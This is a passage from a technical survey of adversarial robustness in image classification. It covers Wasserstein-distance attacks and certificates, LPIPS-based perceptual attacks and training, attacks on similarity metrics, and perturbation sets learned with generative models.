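
These results also show that adversarial training had achieved less than previously estimated. A CIFAR-10 model trained with projected Sinkhorn had 41.2% accuracy against all three attacks at a budget of 0.005, so the 76% that Wong and colleagues reported at a budget twenty times as large was mostly due to the weak attack. Training with Frank–Wolfe instead raised accuracy at 0.005 to 56.8%. On MNIST at a budget of 0.5, it raised accuracy from 0.6% to 59.7%.

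### Certificates based on flows between neighbours

Many certificates work by calculating the lowest and highest values each pixel can take, then following these ranges through the network. Wong and colleagues pointed out that this method fails for Wasserstein distance. Even within a small Wasserstein distance, any single pixel can lose all its intensity to its neighbours or receive theirs, so the ranges are too wide to prove anything.

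Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, instead described a change to an image by the net flow of intensity between each pair of adjacent pixels. A 28 × 28 image has only 1,512 such flows. If one measures the distance between pixels in horizontal and vertical steps, the Wasserstein distance between two images equals the smallest total flow that turns one into the other. This total is the ℓ1 norm of the flows, and robustness certificates for the ℓ1 norm already existed.

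Their defence adds random noise to the flows, classifies thousands of noisy copies and returns the most common label. If the noise level is σ and at least a share p of the copies receive that label, no change smaller than

ρ = (σ/4) · ln(p/(1 − p))

can alter the answer. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, ρ is about 0.011. The certificate is statistical, because the program estimates p from a sample.

Noise on flows damages an image less than independent noise on pixels. Each flow moves brightness from one pixel to its neighbour, so the total brightness of a patch changes only through flows across its edge. At σ = 0.01, half of the MNIST test images were classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.0132, compared with 0.0053 for noise added directly to pixels. The best such radius on CIFAR-10 was only 0.000223, for a model with 77.57% accuracy.

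On MNIST, the defended model withstood Wong and colleagues' attack at budgets about a hundred times the certified ones. Levine and Feizi concluded that the field needed both better certificates and better attacks. The attacks from 2020 suggest that a good part of this gap came from Wong and colleagues' attack being too weak.

*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) builds on the same flows. Pixel values are weighted sums of flows plus a constant, so a developer can merge this calculation into the first layer of many networks and use existing ℓ1 certification tools. Excluding flows that would make a pixel negative avoids certifying impossible images. Wegel and colleagues also ran PGD directly on the flows, which took much less computation than the attacks they compared it with.

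### Which corruptions are cheap

Hu and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance of several corruptions on CIFAR-10 and tested whether Wasserstein training helped against them.

| Corruption | Average Wasserstein distance | Accuracy, ordinary model (%) | Accuracy, Wasserstein-trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Shift by 5% of the width | 1.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Shift by 20% | 3.7 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
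| Rotation by 5° | 0.8 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| Rotation by 20° | 2.8 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Gaussian blur, 3 pixels wide | 0.8 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Gaussian blur, 7 pixels wide | 2.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

Unlike pixel norms, the Wasserstein distance grows roughly in proportion to the size of a shift or rotation, which makes it a more sensible measure of these changes. When the shift increases from 5% to 20%, the Wasserstein distance rises almost fourfold, while the ℓ2 distance only doubles.

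However, even the small shift has a Wasserstein distance 200 times the budget of 0.005 at which ordinary networks already fail. That budget lets an attacker move 0.5% of the intensity by one pixel, which in a CIFAR-10 image is about the total of 15 average values. The attacker can use it to move all the intensity of a few pixels into their neighbours, which looks nothing like a camera movement. A measure can therefore give shifts a moderate size and still exclude them at any budget that models can currently withstand.

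Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the image, which made them look more natural than ℓ∞ noise. Wu and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only with a strong entropy term, which makes the projection approximate. When they weakened the term or projected exactly, the attack changed only a few pixels. The natural look therefore came from the approximation rather than from Wasserstein distance.

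Another limitation is that the same loss of contrast can give very different Wasserstein distances, depending on the picture. Suppose a picture 32 pixels wide has a white left half and a black right half. Halving its contrast turns the white light grey and the black dark grey, which moves a quarter of the intensity 16 pixels, so the distance is 4. If the picture instead has alternating white and black columns, each one pixel wide, the distance is only 0.25. Wasserstein distance is therefore small for changes that rearrange fine detail, such as slight blur, and large for those that even out broad areas, such as fog.

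Fog and brightness also change the total intensity. Under the corrected definition, the perturbation set excludes images with a different total at every budget. This rules out uniform dimming, which had zero distance under the original definition, even though people accept moderate dimming and cameras often produce it.

There is little direct evidence of how well Wasserstein distance matches human perception. Wong and colleagues and Hu and colleagues showed example images but did not report perceptual tests. Sen and colleagues rejected earth mover's distance in their study, but their version moved intensity between brightness levels instead of between places in the image.

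On CIFAR-10, Wasserstein training clearly helped against blur and somewhat against large rotations, but it lowered clean accuracy by ten points. On MNIST, the trained model did worse than the ordinary one under every rotation and blur tested. Hu and colleagues suggested that models would need to withstand attacks with much larger budgets to gain protection against such corruptions. The 5 × 5 limit on transport is another obstacle because it rules out any shift of more than two pixels.

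They also considered restricting the plan so that all intensity moves in similar directions, as in a shift. The obvious constraint limits the variance of the movements, but the resulting set is not convex, so the fast projections no longer apply. Xiao and colleagues' StAdv attack also encourages smooth movement, but only through a penalty.

In *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021) transported patches instead of pixel intensity. They cut both images into patches at several scales and measured how much one image's patches must change to match the other's. The position of a patch doesn't matter, so swapping the two halves of a picture can leave the distance at zero. Their attack can turn a photograph of one volcano into one with several volcanoes of different sizes. The label stays the same, but a measure that ignores layout will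 also miss changes to objects that people recognise by the arrangement of their parts. The attack trains an image generator and does not enforce a budget, so it does not measure robust accuracy over a fixed perturbation set.

### Moving whole images instead of intensity

Newer research often uses "Wasserstein robustness" in a different sense. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) measures the distance between two whole test sets, using a transport plan that matches images in one with images in the other. The attacker's budget covers the whole set, so if it allows an average change of 1 per image, the attacker may leave one image alone and change another by 2. The distance between two individual images is still a pixel norm, so this approach has the same problems with small rotations and shifts.

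*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) also takes the worst case over data distributions within a set distance of the training data. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) seeks a single map that moves all the training examples to harmful positions. These methods address uncertainty about which data a model will receive, but do not make the distance between two pictures more realistic.

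*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) extended Wasserstein attacks from images to time series, using PGD. A time series is a single row of values, so the running-total shortcut gives its Wasserstein distance directly. The paper also tested Levine and Feizi's kind of smoothing as a defence, which improved accuracy somewhat against small attacks but gave no reasonable protection at distances of around 0.06.

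## Distances computed from neural network features

The most direct way to check whether a changed picture still looks like the original is to ask a person. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, built an attack that does this at every step. The attack works but takes far too long for routine use, so most researchers measure similarity with a neural network instead. Such a network is fast and has gradients, but attackers can fool it just as they fool classifiers.

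### Asking a person at every step

People find it hard to give a numerical distance between two pictures, but they can easily say which of several pictures looks closest to an original. Salamati and colleagues therefore used CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method that needs only such choices:

1. The program draws a few altered images from a Gaussian distribution.
2. It blacks out any image that the classifier still labels in the same way as the original.
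3. A person picks the remaining images that look most like the original.
4. The program shifts the distribution towards those picks, adjusts its spread and draws again.

In one version of the attack, the user saw up to four images at a time and picked two, over 180 rounds. If each choice takes three seconds, attacking one photograph takes nine minutes. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 needs fresh attacks on 50,000 images in every pass through the data, so each pass would take about 7,500 hours of human work. Three rounds of 20 images were enough when the attack could only darken the red, green and blue channels, because it had only three settings to find.

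The choices varied little between participants. Twenty participants each looked at ten originals and picked the five closest images from up to 20 candidates. A participant's picks differed from the group average by 0.73 picks, while the five closest images under the ℓ1 norm differed from it by 1.18. The ℓ1 norm therefore matched the group slightly less well than a typical participant did. The candidates had already been through three rounds of human selection, which had probably removed the most obvious differences.

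Salamati and colleagues also attacked MNIST networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes up to a set limit. Their search succeeded on 46.7% to 83.3% of images, depending on the limit, while a one-step attack that stayed within the limit succeeded on 0% to 36.7%. Their search did not limit pixel changes and accepted any digit that people could still read, so the result shows that these networks fail on readable digits, but not that they fail within the limit they were trained for.

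### From structural similarity to LPIPS

Structural similarity (SSIM), a formula from 2004, was an early substitute for human judgement. It compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark in each small window of two images, multiplies the three results, and averages over all windows. Identical images score 1. Halving a picture's contrast without changing its average brightness leaves the brightness and pattern factors at 1 but lowers the contrast factor to (2 × 1 × 0.5)/(1² + 0.5²) = 0.8, so the score is about 0.8.

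In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) looked for a measure closer to human judgement. They collected 484,000 judgements on image patches of 64 × 64 pixels. In most of the questions, people saw a patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the errors of image-processing networks.

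A function fitted directly to human similarity judgements did not generalise well. The internal outputs of networks trained for other tasks, such as classifying photographs, worked much better. Several networks trained without human labels did about as well, but untrained networks did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a network that learns to predict important structure in the world also learns features that match these judgements.

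Their measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares these internal outputs. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used this version in their attacks:

1. Run both images through the same network and record the outputs of several layers. For AlexNet, these are the first five layers that end by setting negative values to zero.
2. Each layer has several channels, so it gives a list of numbers at every position in the image. Divide each list by its Euclidean length, so that its length becomes 1.
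3. Divide all the numbers in a layer by √(w · h), where w and h are the layer's width and height. This stops layers with many positions from dominating.
4. Join all the numbers into one long list φ(x), and measure the Euclidean distance between the lists for the two images:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

Suppose a network has one layer with 2 × 2 positions and two channels. The output changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3) at one position and stays the same at the others. Step 2 turns these two outputs into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance between them is 0.08, which step 3 reduces to 0.02, so the LPIPS distance is the square root of 0.02, or about 0.14. If the output had instead doubled to (6, 8), the distance would be zero, because it depends only on the proportions between channels.

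Zhang and colleagues' original version also multiplies each channel by a weight fitted to the human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights because LPIPS matches human judgement well without them. LPIPS values depend on the network, and distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice as large as those from ResNet-50. A budget of 0.5 is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher names the network and the version of LPIPS.

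*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports how well several measures agree with the human choices in Zhang and colleagues' collection. Over 36,344 comparisons, LPIPS with AlexNet scored 69.8%, SSIM 63.1% and the ℓ2 norm 63.2%. No measure could reach 100%, because the raters often disagreed. On the 12,227 comparisons where all the raters agreed, LPIPS scored 92.4%, SSIM 80.8% and ℓ2 79.7%. On these distortions, SSIM was hardly better than ℓ2, and LPIPS was clearly better than both.

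### DreamSim and larger changes

Judgements of similarity also depend on what people pay attention to. Zhang and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. They used small image patches partly to avoid such questions, so their data mostly concern colour, texture and local shape.

*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduces a distance developed from human judgements of whole images. Fu and colleagues used text-to-image models to generate sets of three related images, and asked people which of two was more similar to the third. The images differed in ways that LPIPS handles poorly, such as object pose, viewpoint, foreground colour or number of items. They wanted judgements that were almost automatic and that all observers shared.

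These data are more relevant than judgements on small patches when a camera turns or an object moves. But a person can call two pictures similar without thinking one is a corrupted copy of the other. Two different dogs in the same pose may look very alike, and a budget large enough to include both would allow changes that no camera or weather could produce. Robustness tests that use such a measure therefore need a budget checked against labels as well as similarity.

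### Attacks within an LPIPS budget

An LPIPS budget ε allows every image x′ whose LPIPS distance d(x, x′) from the original image x is at most ε. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks for this set. The first, perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), follows the usual PGD loop, but the step and the projection are both harder to compute than they are with a pixel norm.

For the step, PPGD treats the loss and the LPIPS features as linear close to the current image. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and let J be the table that lists how much each feature changes when each pixel value changes. The attack looks for the pixel change δ that raises the loss most while moving the features by at most η:

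maximise g · δ, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η.

The best δ points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, which favours changes that raise the loss without moving the features much. Suppose increasing either of two pixel values by 1 raises the loss by 1. Increasing the first pixel by 1 moves the features by 2, while increasing the second by 1 moves them by 1 in a perpendicular direction. With η = 1, increasing both pixels equally allows at most 0.45 each, which raises the loss by 0.89. The best step increases the first pixel by 0.22 and the second by 0.89, which raises the loss by 1.12.

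For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, JᵀJ would have about 23 billion entries, so computing and inverting it is impractical. PPGD instead solves JᵀJδ = g approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the product of JᵀJ with a few vectors of pixel changes. To find Jv for a vector v, it adds a tiny multiple of v to the image and measures how the features change. Backpropagation then multiplies the result by Jᵀ. Five rounds of conjugate gradient gave a usable step.

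The projection is approximate because images within an LPIPS budget do not form a convex set and may have no single nearest point. Laidlaw and colleagues used Newton's method, which uses the current slope to estimate how far to move the image to reach the budget. If the distance is 0.6, the budget is 0.5 and the distance falls by 0.2 for each unit of pixel movement, the first estimate is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 units. The program adds a small margin, measures the distance again and repeats if necessary, usually stopping after two or three steps. The result lies within the budget but isn't guaranteed to be the closest such image.

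Another projection method, bisection, searches along the straight line between the original and the attacked image. One model trained against perceptual attacks had 45.2% accuracy under PPGD with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method. When LPIPS used the attacked model's own features instead of AlexNet's, bisection gave the stronger attack, with 43.3% accuracy compared with 49.7% for Newton's method. Testing with only one projection could therefore overestimate a model's robustness by many percentage points.

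The second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), replaces the limit with a penalty during most of the search. It maximises

loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows with the excess outside it. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and makes λ ten times larger whenever a run ends outside the budget, for up to five runs. If the last image is still outside, LPA projects it back inside. With the penalty, LPA doesn't have to project after every step, and the search can pass through images outside the budget before reaching a harmful one inside.

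LPA needs roughly 600 forward and 400 backward passes through a network for five runs of 40 steps each when a separate network computes LPIPS. Ordinary PGD needs 40 of each for 40 steps. LPA is still practical for testing. It was far stronger than PPGD against the best perceptually trained ImageNet model, which classified only 2.4% of images correctly under LPA and 29.2% under PPGD, both with an LPIPS budget of 0.5.

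*Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used LPIPS only as a penalty, with no final budget, and compared it with penalties based on SSIM and pixel error. All three attacks fooled the classifier every time, but the pixel penalty left visible noise, and the SSIM penalty left noise along the edges of the picture. The LPIPS changes were large in pixel terms and looked somewhat like natural changes in lighting and contrast. This suggests that LPIPS can allow some changes that occur in practice, although the evidence is the researchers' own inspection of examples. Like StAdv, this attack can't measure robust accuracy.

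### What viewers noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS predicts perceptibility. They showed participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk a photograph and an attacked version in random order, each for one second, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second. Participants said whether the two images were the same or different. The researchers tested seven attacks with three budgets each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs.

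| Attack | Noticed, small budget (%) | Noticed, medium budget (%) | Noticed, large budget (%) | Success, medium budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 11 | 39 | 44.3 |
| ℓ2 | 8 | 12 | 51 | 59.0 |
| JPEG | 6 | 16 | 51 | 25.2 |
| StAdv | 8 | 17 | 37 | 34.7 |
| ReColorAdv | 14 | 42 | 75 | 30.8 |
| PPGD | 7 | 9 | 25 | 68.6 |
| LPA | 14 | 27 | 45 | 98.4 |

*Results from Laidlaw and colleagues. Success is the share of attacks that fooled a model trained against the same kind of attack.*

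Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs "different", so rates of 6% or 7% are close to what guessing would produce. The large ℓ∞ budget lets each pixel value change by up to 8 levels out of 255, the same limit that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. On these larger photographs, participants noticed the change 39% of the time, so such noise is more noticeable than its usual description as "imperceptible" suggests.

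The average LPIPS distance for an attack, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of changes that people noticed. The correlations for ℓ2 and SSIM were weaker. Even LPIPS from an untrained network correlated better than ℓ2.

This is strong evidence that LPIPS can compare kinds of attack, but weaker evidence that it can compare single images. Seven attacks at three budgets give at most 21 averages, and averaging hides differences between photographs. If people notice every change in half the photographs and none in the other half, the attack has a perceptibility of 50%. LPIPS might give all these photographs similar distances and still fit the trend across attacks. Errors on single images matter because a perturbation set applies its budget to each image separately.

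The table also shows that attacks with the same LPIPS budget can differ in how often people notice their changes. At a budget of 0.5, participants noticed 9% of PPGD changes and 27% of LPA changes. PPGD needed a budget of 1 to reach a similar rate, 25%. Some of this gap may arise because PPGD uses less of its budget. But LPA is also a stronger search, which makes it more likely to find changes that people notice but to which LPIPS assigns too small a distance.

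Sen and colleagues' negative result is compatible with this. The network distance they rejected used a single layer of the network that their attacks targeted. LPIPS combines several layers, and Laidlaw and colleagues measured it with AlexNet, while most of their attacks targeted other networks and didn't use LPIPS. A measure can also fail Sen and colleagues' stricter test and still correlate highly with average perceptibility. Together, the two studies suggest that LPIPS is a useful guide on average, but that its errors grow when an attacker optimises against the network it uses.

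### Training against perceptual attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues next used LPIPS in a method they called perceptual adversarial training (PAT). PAT generates images with a faster form of LPA that runs once and skips the final projection. These images may exceed the budget, which would be unacceptable in a test but does little harm in training. Training a ResNet-50 this way on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, took about five days on four graphics processors.

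One version computes LPIPS from AlexNet's features. The other computes it from the features of the model being trained, so the measure changes as the model learns. The tests always use AlexNet, so the measure is the same for all models.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard | ℓ∞ training | ℓ2 training | PAT, own features | PAT, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.1 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 75.7 |
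| ℓ∞ attack | 0.0 | 55.7 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2 attack | 0.0 | 3.7 | 41.0 | 37.7 | 41.0 |
| JPEG attack | 0.0 | 10.8 | 56.6 | 53.0 | 55.9 |
| StAdv | 0.0 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 51.3 | 39.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 2.4 | 37.5 | 31.2 | 45.1 | 40.8 |
| All five attacks | 0.0 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| PPGD | 0.0 | 1.5 | 22.0 | 29.2 | 31.1 |
| LPA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

In the row for all five attacks, an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. PAT scored 32.5% without training on any of the five, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. Most of the gain over ℓ2 training came from StAdv and ReColorAdv, the attacks that move pixels or change colours. The AlexNet version had about the same clean accuracy as ℓ2 training and double its score against all five attacks, so the gain doesn't require lower clean accuracy.

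Laidlaw and colleagues explained this by noting that LPIPS gives the five attacks more similar sizes than pixel norms do, so one moderate budget covers most of them. In line with this, nearly every image on which an ℓ2 attack or StAdv succeeded was also vulnerable to LPA. PAT's training had not included these five attacks, but many of the images they produced probably lay within or close to its training budget.

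The result also depends on the size of the training budget. On CIFAR-10, PAT with AlexNet reached 27.8% accuracy against the union of four attacks with a budget of 1, but 16.7% with a budget of 0.7. Training on all four attacks, using the worst one for each image, reached 21.4%. PAT with the model's own features did about as well, at 21.9%, and took a quarter of the time.

The model's 2.4% accuracy under LPA shows how poorly it withstands attacks from the full LPIPS set. Participants noticed 27% of LPA changes at this budget, so the figure doesn't purely measure robustness to invisible changes. But most changes went unnoticed, and LPA fooled the model on nearly every image. Laidlaw and colleagues did not ask viewers to label the attacked images, so their study can't show whether the visible changes altered any labels.

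PAT also helped with common corruptions as measured by relative mCE, which on the ImageNet-100 version of ImageNet-C was 55 for standard training, 41 for ℓ2 training and 37 for PAT with the model's own features. For weather corruptions, however, standard training scored best, at 56, compared with 60 for PAT and 71 for ℓ2 training. Relative mCE also leaves out clean error, which was 27.4% for this PAT model and 10.9% for the standard one, so the standard model would probably make fewer total errors in fog or snow. By contrast, Kireev and colleagues' relaxed form of LPIPS training improved average accuracy on corrupted images.

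### Fooling the measure

LPIPS is a neural network, so small changes to an image can produce large errors in the distance. Ghildyal and Liu tested this on comparisons where all the raters had agreed which of two distorted images was closer to the original. They changed the closer image slightly, until LPIPS ranked it as the more distant one.

Their PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to about 4 levels out of 255. They checked examples by eye and found the changes imperceptible, but did not run a new study with viewers. They also tried an attack that changes a single pixel and needs no gradients.

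| Measure | Agreement with people (%) | Reversed by PGD (%) | Reversed by changing one pixel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 79.7 | 24 | 43 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 54 | 18 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4 | 78 | 82 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8 | 88 | 66 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 21 | 67 |

*VGG is an older image classifier. The last two columns cover only comparisons that the measure first ranked as people did. Figures from Ghildyal and Liu.*

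LPIPS was among the measures that agreed best with human judgments and also among the easiest to fool. DISTS also uses network features and agreed well with human judgments, without being weak to PGD attacks. It smooths the features, then compares their overall statistics instead of matching them position by position. But changing one pixel still reversed two-thirds of its rankings.

These percentages measure how often an attack changes a ranking, so they also depend on how much the two distorted images' distances differed before the attack. Ghildyal and Liu found that when a measure had ranked a pair wrongly before the attack, the two distances were much closer together and attacks reversed the ranking more often. The percentages therefore don't measure the size of the error in an LPIPS budget.

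The direction of the error also matters. Ghildyal and Liu made the measured distance large for an image that still looked close to the original. With an LPIPS budget, this kind of error excludes harmless changes that belong in the perturbation set, so a model could pass every test and still fail on some invisible changes. The opposite error admits images that look clearly different but have a small LPIPS distance. A model's robust accuracy would then fall because of failures on changes that the budget was supposed to exclude, some of which might alter the label.

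An LPIPS attack searches for the second kind of error as a side effect, because the PPGD step favours pixel changes that hardly move the features, whether or not people can see them. If AlexNet's features barely respond to some visible pattern, the attack can add a lot of that pattern with little increase in LPIPS distance. A study of ordinary distortions would seldom include such patterns, so good agreement with human judgements in that study doesn't guarantee good agreement during an attack.

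When the distance is computed from the classifier's own features, the attacker searches for an image that changes the network's answer while keeping its internal outputs close to the original ones. The perturbation set therefore depends on the model's weaknesses, so two models with the same numerical budget are tested against different sets of images. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this in their main tests by computing every distance with AlexNet, but any blind spots in AlexNet then affect every result.

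### Measures built to resist attack

Attackers don't always have access to the measure they want to fool, so Ghildyal and Liu made adversarial images against the AlexNet version of LPIPS and tested them on other measures. They first displaced pixels with StAdv and kept 2,726 images whose changes they judged imperceptible. They then added noise to these images with 20 steps of PGD.

| Measure | Agreement with people before the attack (%) | Rankings reversed (%) |
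|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 77 | 12 |
| SSIM | 77 | 26 |
| LPIPS, VGG | 85 | 43 |
| E-LPIPS | 90 | 33 |
| DISTS | 89 | 33 |
| ST-LPIPS, AlexNet | 91 | 13 |

E-LPIPS averages the LPIPS distance over many randomly transformed copies of the images, so an attack must work on most copies. ST-LPIPS, an earlier measure by Ghildyal and Liu, changes the network's layers to make it less sensitive to small shifts. ST-LPIPS did best of the learned measures here, agreeing closely with people's judgments and having few of its rankings reversed. But the attack targeted ordinary LPIPS, and one aimed at ST-LPIPS would probably reverse more of its rankings.

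In 2023, Sara Ghazanfari and her co-authors proposed two measures designed to resist attack. R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS trained on attacked images as well as ordinary distortions. As with classifiers, this adversarial training does not guarantee that a stronger attack will fail. LipSim does offer a guarantee, because its network limits how quickly the features can change as the pixels change.

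Suppose the distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their features, and a change to the pixels never moves the features by more than the change's own ℓ2 norm. Adding noise of ℓ2 norm 0.1 to an image can then change its distance from any other image by at most 0.1. If one image is at a distance of 0.4 from the original and another at 0.7, an attacker who changes only the first needs noise of norm at least 0.3 to reverse their order.

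This guarantee prevents small pixel changes from producing large distances, which is the error that Ghildyal and Liu exploited. It doesn't prevent very different images from having a small distance. A network with the same output for every image would satisfy the limit, but the distance between any two images would be zero.

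## Perturbation sets learned from example pairs and generative models

No one can write a formula for every effect that lighting may have on an image, but the same room can be photographed under 25 different lighting conditions. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) proposes learning the perturbation set from such photographs. The method needs only pairs of images in which one is a changed version of the other, and it makes projection as easy as under an ℓ2 norm.

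### A generator with a budget

Wong and Kolter used a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which consists of three networks that learn together:

- The encoder takes the original image x and its changed version x̃, and summarises the change as a list of numbers z, called the latent vector.
- The prior network takes only x, and predicts which latent vectors are likely. Its output is a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each number.
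- The generator g takes x and z, and tries to reproduce x̃.

Training rewards accurate reproductions. It also penalises differences between the encoder's latent vectors and the prior network's predictions, so that the vectors for real changes stay in a region that depends only on x. The perturbation set is everything that the generator produces from a ball in that region:

S(x) = {g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + σ(x) · u, ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε}.

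An attacker searches over u with PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the generator, takes a step, and shortens u to length ε if it is longer, the usual ℓ2 projection. As in Kaufmann and colleagues' attacks, the shape of the set in pixel space doesn't matter, but here a network has learned the corruptions from data, while theirs were written by hand.

Easy projection doesn't guarantee a strong attack, because the loss can still have many peaks as u changes, as it does when an image rotates.

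Wong and Kolter chose the budget by encoding held-out pairs and taking the smallest ball that contained all the resulting vectors. They preferred a set that was too large to one that was too small, because a small set would leave out real changes.

### What a good learned set should contain

Wong and Kolter stated two conditions for a learned set S(x). The "necessary subset" condition requires the set to contain, for each observed changed image x̃, some image x′ within distance δ of it. The "sufficient likelihood" condition requires that latent vectors drawn at random from the ball give the observed change a high enough probability on average. Without the first condition, an attack's search could miss real corruptions. The second matters to developers who want random samples for training.

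They proved that a CVAE meets both conditions if training makes its errors small enough. The main step for the necessary subset condition is to show that the generator's error is small at some point near the center of the encoder's Gaussian distribution. Suppose the squared error averages 0.009 over this distribution, and a ball around the center holds 90% of the probability. Some point in the ball must have a squared error of at most 0.009/0.9 = 0.01, because otherwise the ball alone would push the average above 0.009. The rest of the proof shows that this point also lies within a limited distance of the prior network's prediction.

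The bound for sufficient likelihood is much looser because it multiplies the error by a factor that grows exponentially with the mismatch between the encoder and the prior network. Both theorems assume that training has reached a given loss. Wong and Kolter note that real CVAEs may not reach the theoretical limit, so they also measured the errors on test images.

Neither condition excludes bad images from the set. Wong and Kolter give an example in which the generator's error is zero almost everywhere but spikes to 100 in a very narrow region. The average error can still be below 0.01. Random samples would almost never land on the spike, but an attacker searches for such points.

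### Corruptions on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter trained the CVAE on 12 of the standard corruptions at the highest severity, leaving out the three kinds of noise. This took 22 hours on one graphics card, and adversarially training a classifier took another 28. They attacked each classifier with 50 steps of PGD at three budgets, which contain 25%, 50% and 75% of the latent vectors for real corruptions.

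| Training | Clean | The 12 corruptions | Three other corruptions | Attack, ε = 2.7 | Attack, ε = 3.9 | Attack, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial, in the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
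| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 20.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

*Accuracy (%), from Wong and Kolter.*

Training on random samples from the generator improved accuracy more than training on the corrupted images it had learned from, perhaps because the generator can also produce mixtures of corruptions and intermediate strengths. Adversarial training added almost nothing on ordinary corruptions but helped under attack, especially at the largest budget.

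The two models trained with pixel norms withstood the attack better than the model trained on the corrupted images, even though they weren't trained on these corruptions. This is odd if the attack mostly finds harmful fog and blur. It may be because some of the images the attack finds differ from real corruptions in small details, which pixel-norm training makes a model less sensitive to.

Wong and Kolter also produced certificates much as Levine and Feizi did, but they added Gaussian noise to the latent vector instead of adding noise to flows. If the most common label has a share of at least p among 10,000 noisy versions, no latent change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where σ is now the noise level. With σ = 3.19, they certified 39.4% of test images at a radius of 3.9, which covers most defocus blur and JPEG compression, but none at a radius of 10.2. Noise with σ = 3.19 typically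 gives a latent vector a length of about 23, close to the edge of the learned set.

These certificates apply only to images that the generator can produce, so a photograph taken in real fog is covered only if the generator can reproduce it exactly.

### Changes in lighting

The lighting experiment used photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The model's task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. No lighting condition counts as the "clean" one, so the CVAE learned from random pairs of photographs of the same scene.

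| Training | Real lighting changes | Attack, ε = 7.35 | Attack, ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting condition | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Photographs in all lighting conditions | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Adversarial, in the learned set | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

*Accuracy (%), from Wong and Kolter. A budget of 7.35 contains half of the latent vectors for real lighting changes, and 17 contains all of them.*

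Here the real photographs were better training data than the generator's samples. A developer who has photographs in many lighting conditions and cares about average accuracy should train on them directly. Adversarial training helps only against the worst lighting in the set, and at the full budget the attack starts to add dark shadows that hide objects. The certified model had 30.7% accuracy under real lighting changes and 12.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 7.35.

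### Learning from unpaired images

Pairs are hard to collect for weather because the same street rarely appears in sunshine and in snow with the same cars in the same places. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) avoided the need for pairs by using MUNIT, an image-translation network that learns from one collection of sunny pictures and another of snowy ones, without labels or matching scenes. This gave them a "model of natural variation" G(x, δ), where x is a picture and δ is a short list of settings that control, for instance, how much snow appears. In many of their experiments δ had eight settings between 0 and 1, so projection only requires clipping each setting to that range.

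They then trained classifiers in three ways. Model-based robust training draws several random settings and keeps those with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training uses gradients to search for high-loss settings, and model-based data augmentation trains on all the random draws.

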